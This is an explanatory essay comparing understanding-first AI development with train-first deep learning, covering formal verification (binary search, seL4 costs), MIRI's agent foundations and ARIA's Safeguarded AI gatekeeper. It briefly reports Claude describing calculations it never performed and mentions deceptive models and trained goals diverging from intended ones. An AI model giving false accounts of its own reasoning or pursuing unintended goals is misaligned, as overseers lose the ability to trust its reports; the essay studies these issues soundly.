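# Can understanding-first AI development compete with empirical deep learning?

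## The two approaches and the argument from verified software

In understanding-first AI development, people build a system only after they have a theory or proof of how it will behave. In train-first development, they produce a system by large-scale training, then test and study it. The leading AI companies all train first. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think this is the wrong order for very capable systems. The usual reply is that waiting for understanding would take so much time and money that a project would fall far behind, and its careful system would hardly matter. Ordinary software provides the longest record for testing that reply, because specialists have been able to prove programs correct for decades, yet most programmers have never tried.

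### How a trained system comes about

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns text into numbers, combines these with the parameters over many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, the training data and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but not the values of the parameters, which start out random.

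Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on real text, measures how far its prediction was from the actual next word, and works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error. It then adjusts them all slightly. If θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is a small step size. After an enormous number of steps, the model predicts text well but is not yet much of an assistant. Jan Leike, who worked on the next stage at OpenAI, describes it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. People write sample answers for the model to copy, and people compare the model's own answers. A separate model learns to predict those comparisons, and its predictions become the score for another round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes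 recent gains to larger models and to techniques that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

Nobody writes down a trained system's behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts this with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Chris Olah, he says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers control the training conditions, but the structure that emerges inside the system is hard to predict or explain.

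Anthropic's researchers traced the internal workings of Claude as it answered questions easy enough to answer almost instantly. Sometimes Claude's written answer described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had happened (Fortune, 2025). Nobody wrote an instruction to invent the working, so nobody could have found this behaviour by reading the code. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* similarly quotes the 2026 safety report as saying that new capabilities and behaviours are often difficult to predict "even for developers".

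So developers have to study the model after it is finished. They question it, score it on standard tests, try to trick it, and examine its internals. Amodei concedes that questioning is weakest for deceptive models, where it matters most, because their answers are poor evidence about them.

Understanding-first developers would instead begin with a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and would use only designs whose behaviour they could derive from that statement. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sketched one version, in which an AI agent consists of separate modules (a predictive model, a set of goals, a learning component) and guarantees about the modules combine into a guarantee about the whole. They took encouragement from seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers had proved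 correct. Proof is the strictest form of understanding, and a good theory might fall well short of it and still be useful. This affects how closely the record of verified software applies to understanding-first AI.

### A proof of one line of code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, with a machine checking the proof. One line of code is enough to illustrate each part of this process.

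To find a name in a sorted list, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. This is binary search, and it needs the midpoint between two positions, `low` and `high`. The obvious line is:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

The division drops any remainder. The specification is the precise statement of what this line must do: for all whole numbers with 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,647, `mid` equals their average, rounded down. The upper limit is the largest value that fits in a 32-bit signed integer.

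In his textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and also tested it. Some two decades later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained that the program had a bug in a simple-looking line, which computes the midpoint as half of `low + high`. When the sum exceeds the largest integer the variable can hold, it wraps round to a negative number, and half of that is still negative. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

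SBV, a tool that turns small programs into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, pins the fault down. Its documentation gives the failing input: with both numbers at 2,147,483,647, the computed midpoint is −1. One of Bloch's repairs is:

`mid = low + (high - low) / 2`

The proof that this version meets the specification takes four steps.

1. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low lies between 0 and high, so it fits in the integer.
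2. Halve the difference and round down. The result, call it d, lies between 0 and high − low.
3. Then low + d lies between low and high, so this sum fits too, and nothing wraps round.
4. Because low is a whole number, adding it before or after rounding makes no difference, so low + d equals (low + high) / 2 rounded down.

SBV's documentation reports the same verdict for its corrected midpoint: no overflow, and a computed value that is right for every permitted input.

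Testing this line on every permitted input would take roughly 73 years at a billion tests a second, because the specification allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers, even for one line with two inputs. Sampling from those pairs would have caught this fault easily, since nearly half of them overflow. But tests on lists of ordinary size would have missed it, because the line fails only on lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. The four steps above don't refer to any particular input, so they also cover inputs that nobody thought to test.

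People skip steps and make mistakes, so verification adds a checker. The author writes the proof in a formal language using a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and the assistant's comparatively small core program checks each inference. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains in its guidance on Rocq (then called Coq) that searching for a proof and checking it are separate tasks, and only the checking has to be trustworthy. A proof that passes the check is therefore accepted whether it came from a brilliant mathematician or an unreliable piece of software.

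The proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything it takes for granted. For the midpoint, this includes the specification, the description of 32-bit arithmetic, the checker, and whatever turns the line into instructions on a chip. Carneiro (2023), writing on Lean's community forum, listed the trusted base of a compiled Lean program, from the soundness of the logic through two successive compilers to the hardware. Some of this base can be reduced. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends independent checkers, so that a bug in one need not matter. The specification is harder to reduce. Even under the strictest procedure in Lean's reference manual, meant for cases such as proofs from an unaligned AI, a person still has to make sure that the theorem means what it appears to mean.

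Bentley's proof failed inside its trusted base. It holds for whole numbers of unlimited size, but computers use integers of limited size. Such a difference between what somebody proved and what people wanted to be true is called the specification gap.

The list of assumptions grows quickly for an AI system. Russell and colleagues write the general form of a guarantee as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the midpoint, φ and ψ each fit on one line. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* what φ and ψ would be for a self-driving car. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. The system includes a trained network with a great many parameters. The environment is rush-hour traffic, whose relevant variables may be impossible even to list. The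 property might be that the camera software recognises humans, but nobody has a formal definition of "human" to use in the proof.

### What it would mean to keep pace

People who say that a safe approach "can't compete" may mean several things. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. Which kind matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo notes that when the first project past some threshold gains control of everything, a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In a slow economic transition, cost and performance decide the outcome and the date hardly matters. The history of verified software shows the need for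 a fourth kind, adoption, because the people who build systems may not use a method even if it is sound and affordable.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes a different distinction. An approach is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it to build AI without losing the whole lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A proved system that did everything its rivals did, but arrived ten years late, would meet only the second test. One that arrived on time but could only steer trains would meet only the first. Hubinger devised these tests for proposals within machine learning and expressly set aside any plan to start again from safer foundations, but the definitions can also be applied to such plans. Amodei hopes that export controls on chips might give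 democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to understand their models. An understanding-first project would have to finish in roughly that time or bring about a longer pause.

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes: no tax, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where the aligned system loses all its performance. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to respond, which were to get developers to accept the tax or to reduce it.

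Leike's essay gives rough estimates of the tax for train-first systems, divided into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, cost perhaps 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. The delay was about nine months at first and later about three. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But in one respect, InstructGPT's performance tax was negative. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the unaligned GPT-3, with 175 billion, because the smaller model had been trained to be helpful. Developers paid for that alignment largely because it improved the product.

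Proof by hand takes far more work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites 20 person-years for the 8,700 lines of seL4 (a person-year is what one person does in a year). According to Leike, however, a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they aren't sold to impatient customers, as long as that research is a small enough share of the total budget. An understanding-first system built only for such work would face less competitive pressure than one built for the market.

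### The argument

With these terms the case against understanding-first development can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Understanding-first alignment faces burdens like those of proved software: somebody must write the specification, model the world the system acts in, and carry the proof or theory through.
2. Proved software was costly, small and rarely adopted.
3. Its guarantees were only as good as their assumptions.
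4. AI developers will not accept a comparable burden.

Therefore understanding-first development cannot keep pace with train-first development.

The argument rests mainly on the claims about burden and about what developers will accept. Certainty might justify a very heavy burden, but the claim about assumptions implies that verification cannot provide certainty. The conclusion also depends on what "keep pace" means. If rivals are months apart, delay alone is enough to establish the conclusion. If the question is whether a proved system could ever match a trained one, the argument needs premises about capability that the record of verified software may not supply.

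All four premises are open to dispute. The comparison with verified software may overstate the difficulty, since Seshia and colleagues suggest leaving the learned component unspecified and proving something simpler about the whole system, such as that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object. Kleppmann expects AI to write the proofs and make verification vastly cheaper. If that happens, the cost of proving software by hand will be a poor guide to future costs. A proof's assumptions are written down, so critics can challenge them and a running system can monitor them, whereas the assumptions behind passed tests usually go unstated. What developers will accept depends on law as well as price, because a standard that bound every company would remove much of the advantage of skipping the work.

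## What understanding-first alignment proposals require, and how past attempts fared

Understanding-first proposals differ greatly in how much people would have to understand before building anything, although the argument from verified software treats them as a single approach with a single burden. For the most demanding, researchers would first need a theory of reasoning itself, so that they could follow how an advanced AI works from the start. Others would allow a trained system that nobody understands, as long as somebody can prove limits on what it does in a well-described environment. The least demanding concern single devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Funded groups have tried each of the first two approaches, and each group changed course within about three years.

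### A theory of reasoning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the most sustained attempt at such a theory. Its 2014 agenda, known as agent foundations, concerned agents in general, meaning anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. In the usual mathematics, an agent is like a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees a picture, presses buttons, and could in principle learn everything about the game. But according to MIRI (2018), an AI system in the real world has no clean boundary with its surroundings, is smaller than the world it reasons about, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts with conflicting goals.

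Logical induction is an example of this work. In ordinary probability theory, if statement A logically implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Since every theorem follows from the axioms, a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. No real reasoner can do that. It needs to be able to give a one-in-ten chance that some distant digit of π is a 7, then revise that figure as it calculates. MIRI's researchers treated these probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The researchers proved that many sensible habits of reasoning follow from this condition and that a program can meet it, although the program is far too slow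 to use.

MIRI didn't mind that, because it judged its results by a different standard, which it called deconfusion: becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the example of infinity. If infinity plus 8 is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to this. After Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century, an ordinary student could see that subtraction doesn't work that way for infinite quantities. Soares thought that people's ideas about "optimization" and about "aiming" an AI at a goal, including his own, were still as confused as ideas about infinity were in 1700.

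Soares used an analogy to evolution to argue against training a capable system first and working out the concepts afterwards. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but those brains came to pursue things that had only correlated with reproduction in the past, and people now use birth control. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters by which developers train today's models, might similarly produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its trainers selected for. However, evolution also produced general intelligence without any understanding of how it works, and Soares expected that AI developers could do the same. If he was right, developers need the understanding for safety but not for capability, so rivals can skip it without slowing down.

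Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had strong doubts about this work. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety research estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, then lowered the estimate to about 10% to allow for other lines of research. The main reason for doubt was that the research head had found no case where a complete, axiomatic description of ideal reasoning had helped anybody design, explain or repair an actual AI system. Such descriptions already existed, the best known being AIXI, an imaginary agent that would need unlimited computing power. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic, either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers, and afterward judged that the work had little potential compared with other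 technical research.

As the reviewer acknowledged, neglect by outsiders is fairly weak evidence. Philosophers had also largely ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which the reviewer thought was good philosophy. The missing precedent seems harder to dismiss. The reviewer also expected that developers could use human examples and approval to train systems to reason as people do, which would leave the theory little to add. Developers later built their assistants in roughly this way, although that doesn't show whether the assistants are safe. Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI despite the doubts, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

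### The attempt to replace gradient descent

In 2017 MIRI started a second programme, which involved much more engineering. Its most ambitious aim was a new foundation for optimization, which means finding things that score well on some measure. Gradient descent is so useful because it works for almost any score a computer can calculate. MIRI wanted a method that applied just as broadly, for some of the same reasons, but produced things people could understand and direct. It also looked for parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, and built software to experiment with alignment problems that nobody had yet expressed in code. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks precise statements about what each part of a program takes in and gives back.

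MIRI said it was not trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. Soares added that the new methods wouldn't be recognising cat pictures any time soon. In Kokotajlo's terms, MIRI gave up on cost and performance from the start and relied entirely on the date. It hoped to clear up enough confusion to hand over its understanding before somebody else built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The programme could therefore have succeeded without producing a competitive system, provided that the companies building AGI were willing and able to use its findings.

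The effort was small. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019. By then MIRI had hired eight, with a ninth about to start, and had about 30 staff in total. It spent between $5.5 million and $6 million in 2019 and a little over $7.4 million in 2020, some of it on moving people out of Berkeley during the pandemic. These sums also paid for agent foundations and for running the organisation. If all 30 people had worked only on the new programme from 2017 to 2020, the total would have been 120 person-years, so the real figure must be well below that.

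At the end of 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Part of the reason was that the work was moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers faced a deadline and should abandon a project that would miss it, even if its ideas were sound. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments.

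Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If MIRI executed the plan badly, another team might do better. A flaw in the theory would count against this design but perhaps not others, while the difficulty of the subject would count against every attempt to do the job quickly. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because MIRI kept the research private by default for fear of helping others build dangerous systems sooner. They know only that the people who believed in the approach most, and had the money to continue, judged that it would not be ready in time. That judgement is decent evidence about the timing but rather poor evidence about whether the approach can work at all.

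MIRI then moved away from technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research, aiming for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Abram Demski, a researcher there, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the change. MIRI also mentioned a new technical governance team (MIRI, 2024), and later said that technical research had stopped being its main focus in about 2022 (MIRI, 2025).

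A shortage of money doesn't explain the retreat. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020 because it had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others that year. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, much the same as in 2020, but mainly on other work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, and that two large gifts followed, one of them $10 million.

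### Proofs around a system nobody understands

The intermediate proposals depend less on understanding the AI and more on understanding the environment where it will work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common framework. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all prominent in AI or AI safety. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a machine-checkable proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world as modelled.

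Suppose that an AI is to control part of an electricity grid. The world model would describe how demand, weather and equipment behave and how they respond to each command. One possible specification, adapted from an example in Dalrymple's plans for a British research programme, is:

P(someone is harmed when the AI acts, and would not have been if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Comparing the outcome with doing nothing avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also means that an AI that stood by during a preventable accident would meet the specification. Even a one-line specification requires someone to make and defend choices like this, and someone still has to define "harmed" in terms of things like voltages and hospitals.

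The framework does not restrict how developers produce the AI. They may train it by gradient descent and never learn how it works inside. The guarantee holds if the verifier can show that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. This differs greatly from MIRI's programme. Developers would keep the method that made AI capable, and would have to explain the grid but not the AI controlling it. They could even use trained AI to write the world model and look for the proof.

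Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives selected levels.

| Component | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
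| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 9: a sound upper limit on the chance of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier searches the possible inputs, with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered. Level 10 requires a proof that a person could read, but the paper considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people need only trust the checker. The proof about the midpoint of a list easily reaches level 9 because its specification is narrow and its world model consists of 32-bit arithmetic. An AI that advises patients would need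 much higher levels for the specification and the world model before a level 9 verifier was worth having.

Designers can mix levels within one system, using strict models for sensors, for example, and looser ones for people. The world model can list a range of things a person might do rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the AI is safe for all of them. This avoids the need for a theory of human behaviour. But the longer the list, the fewer actions the AI can safely take, so its performance is likely to suffer.

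Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the authors calculate that a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that guarantee is only about 37% if the error rate is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if it is one in a million. An AI that runs a grid for years takes many steps, so its world model would have to be extremely accurate, or people would have to keep checking it against events and correcting it. Critics doubt that anybody could write adequate models or specifications for open-ended settings. The authors reply that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world.

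They also accept much of the complaint about how much work guarantees require. Guarantees at the upper levels currently impose a "very high burden" of specialist labour, even for fairly simple properties of software. They propose having AI do most of that work. They suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it act only by submitting proofs to a checker, so that it would know little about the outside world and have no way to affect it. In a more radical version, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would replace the trained network with ordinary code that a machine could verify.

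### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has made the largest attempt to put the framework into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, listed three claims that the programme would try to disprove, which together cover most of the case against understanding-first development. The claims were that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that customers would choose mainstream AI even if the safeguarded kind worked.

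The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which would work roughly as follows.

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a safety specification. People audit every change.
2. Developers adapt a powerful trained model into a controller for the task, in a form that is easier to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that the controller's chance of causing an unsafe outcome stays below an agreed limit, for every starting condition in the model.
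4. A checker, itself formally verified, examines the proof. Operators deploy the controller only if the proof passes.

Dalrymple wanted to show, in at least one field such as balancing electricity supply, that a safeguarded system could outperform existing operations and be more robust. But the larger strategy required much less than parity with unrestricted AI. In a simple game-theoretic model, the major powers would all have reason to keep to the gatekeeper route if it reduced the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. The powers could therefore accept an alignment tax (the value lost by taking the safer route) of nearly 95%, as long as they all accepted it, but a company that did so alone would presumably not survive.

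ARIA cut the training stage first. It had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant.

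ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. These were meant to show that companies could sell powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. That made sense while companies might still hold back high-risk AI from open release, but the speed of progress had disproved that hypothesis, according to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

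Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In May 2026, Ammann published a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, confirming that the £18 million would go to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027. Of its £59 million, £22 million is going to eight security projects, whose targets include code used on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also accepting further proposals on a rolling basis. According to the funding page of its *Safeguarded AI*, work under this call runs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system.

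ARIA is letting the first round of projects on physical systems run to completion. For one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built models of its processes, which gives some idea of the preparation a world model needs even for a single industry. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists a now-closed project by Vanessa Kosoy. In 2020, her work on reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true was among the research MIRI was proudest of.

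Trained AI therefore overtook the programme in two ways, by making part of its research unnecessary and by reaching the open market before any gatekeeper existed. As a result, and most importantly for competitiveness, ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested whether a verified controller could outperform unverified ones, though nobody has shown that it can't. Under the new programme, companies still train the AI first, and ARIA's teams then use it to build other things that people can verify. Ammann points out that the value of this help still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

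### Cyc and the bitter lesson

People who doubt understanding-first AI often point to Cyc, a much older and larger failure. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His staff wrote down, in formal logic, facts and rules too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that a person can't be in two places at once and that dead people don't buy things. They had to divide the facts into separate contexts because some contradict each other, such as "vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire". Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

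In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc, a hand-written database of common knowledge, would take 350 person-years and about 250,000 rules. By his death in 2023, it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and it held around 30 million facts and rules. Businesses and government agencies found uses for it, but it never learned much on its own. Language models trained on ordinary text acquired far broader, though less reliable, common knowledge without anyone writing rules by hand.

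Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave the best-known explanation for such failures in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers like to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress stalls. Meanwhile, computing power gets cheaper, and general methods that can take advantage of it, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. His examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built around human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

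Neither MIRI nor ARIA proposed writing down what an AI should know, as Cyc did. If they had, Cyc would be close to a decisive precedent against them, because it had a capable leader, four decades and a budget that few academic projects could match. MIRI wrote in 2018 that it wanted transparent cognition without returning to "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI), the usual name for hand-coded symbolic systems like Cyc. MIRI's new optimization method was supposed to be general in the way that gradient descent is, and Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* argues for general methods. Dalrymple quoted that essay in the first ARIA thesis as a reason not to have people hard-code a list of the kinds of things that exist. People would design a language for describing the world, and AI would write most of the descriptions.

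Cyc's size suggests that the human audit in ARIA's original plan could be difficult. If an AI wrote a world model as large as Cyc, with about 30 million rules, and experts spent one minute on each, the audit would take about 280 person-years. A minute isn't long to decide whether a rule is true, let alone whether it conflicts with any of the others. A model of one electricity grid would be much smaller, so the problem is manageable for narrow systems, but it may not be for an AI that is supposed to do any job a person can do.

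MIRI's programme rejected hand-coding, but Sutton's lesson still bears on it. Developers using gradient descent can make progress without understanding why it works, by buying more chips, training a larger model and finding out what it can do. A programme that waits for understanding at every step can go only as fast as its best thinkers can work things out, and MIRI had few of them. AI systems couldn't do this theoretical work in 2020. If they could, the disadvantage would shrink, because researchers could then use computing power to gain understanding too.

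Past cases give some support for developing theory, but less for developing it first. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. Soares cites Michael Faraday, who discovered many electrical and magnetic effects that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Both are good reasons to want a theory, but engineers were building bridges before they had one, and Maxwell worked from Faraday's results. Perhaps people usually need a working example before they can find the theory that explains it. Defenders of MIRI's approach can answer that society survived the collapsed bridges but might not survive a comparable mistake with a very powerful AI. That is a strong argument for wanting the theory early, but it doesn't make the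 theory easier to find.

The attempts so far were also tiny by industry standards. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than 150 times MIRI's total spending that year. Cyc shows that an understanding-first project can fail even with ample time, but its 2,000 person-years went into a kind of AI that today's proponents also reject. The kind they favour has received much less work. On the most generous count, MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent used six times the labour that went into proving the 8,700 lines of seL4 correct.

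## What it cost to prove software correct by hand

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware directly and nothing restricts what it can do, so a single fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel reduces this risk by leaving as much as possible out of the kernel. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, while the microkernel passes messages between programs, controls access to memory and decides what runs next. In the seL4 microkernel, a program also needs a capability, a token of permission, for almost everything it asks the kernel to do. Researchers in Sydney designed seL4 so that they could prove it correct, and finished the main proof in July 2009. They also recorded how long each part took, so seL4 is an unusually well-documented case of how much work proof by hand takes.

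### One kernel, described three times

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail.

1. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, gives the effect of every request that a program can make.
2. The executable specification, about 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype in Haskell, which the team could run on simulated hardware.
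3. The C code, about 8,700 lines, is the kernel itself. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast.

The levels of specification differ in how they treat the choice of what to run next. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) explains that the abstract specification lets the kernel pick any task that is ready and leaves the rule for choosing to the lower levels.

The team then proved that each level stays within the one above. If B(X) is the set of everything X can do, they showed:

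B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

The C code therefore never crashes, never enters an endless loop and never does anything the abstract specification rules out, as long as the components that the proof takes for granted work correctly. In 2009 these included the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The group later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer depended on the compiler being correct.

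Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, the kernel keeps some tasks in a list where each entry points to the next and previous entries, and one invariant is that the backward pointers are correct. Only a few functions use the list, but a stray write anywhere in the kernel could corrupt it, so the team had to show that no operation does. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

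### Where the time went

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break the effort down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and general methods | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the abstract and executable specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the executable specification and the C code | 3 |

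The proof work took 20.5 person-years, about nine times as much as designing and writing the kernel. It produced 200,000 lines of Isabelle. People wrote about 165,000 of those by hand for seL4, and the rest are libraries and tool-generated proofs.

Most of the nine person-years spent on tools and methods would not have to be repeated, because they produced things that any later project could reuse, such as libraries for reasoning about fixed-size machine integers. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. The team expected that it could verify another kernel of the same kind in six, or eight including the design and code. That was a forecast by the people with the most practice, so 11 is the safer estimate of the work a new project would have to repeat.

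Later proofs took less work because they could build on the first. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took about seven months of one person's time, because the team could reason about the short abstract specification instead of the C code. The team estimated that a direct proof about the code would have taken ten times as long.

Verification hardly slowed the kernel. Sending a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified version, against 206 in a comparable unverified kernel with hand-tuned assembly. In the 1970s, a UCLA team had needed simplifications that made its kernel ten times slower. However, seL4's worst-case delay in responding to hardware was about ten times longer than its developers thought achievable. Shortening it would have meant letting the kernel pause during complicated operations, and each pause would have needed more invariants. In Kokotajlo's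 terms, seL4 was close to performance-competitive for most uses but far from cost-competitive with ordinary software.

### Comparing verified systems

People often compare such projects by their proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof for each line of program. For seL4 the ratio is 19 lines of proof per line of C. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, reports that proofs take up 44% of the text of CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, while the compiler and the definitions of its languages take up 24%. That is fewer than two lines of proof per line of compiler or language definition, but it isn't directly comparable with seL4's ratio because the 24% includes part of CompCert's specification. Shares of text also don't show how many years the work took.

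Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, who blogs as microkerneldude, is critical of these ratios. The figures below come from his *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). CertiKOS is another verified kernel. Ironclad's developers relied on an automatic solver instead of guiding each proof by hand.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
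|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 68 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 5 | 9.5 |

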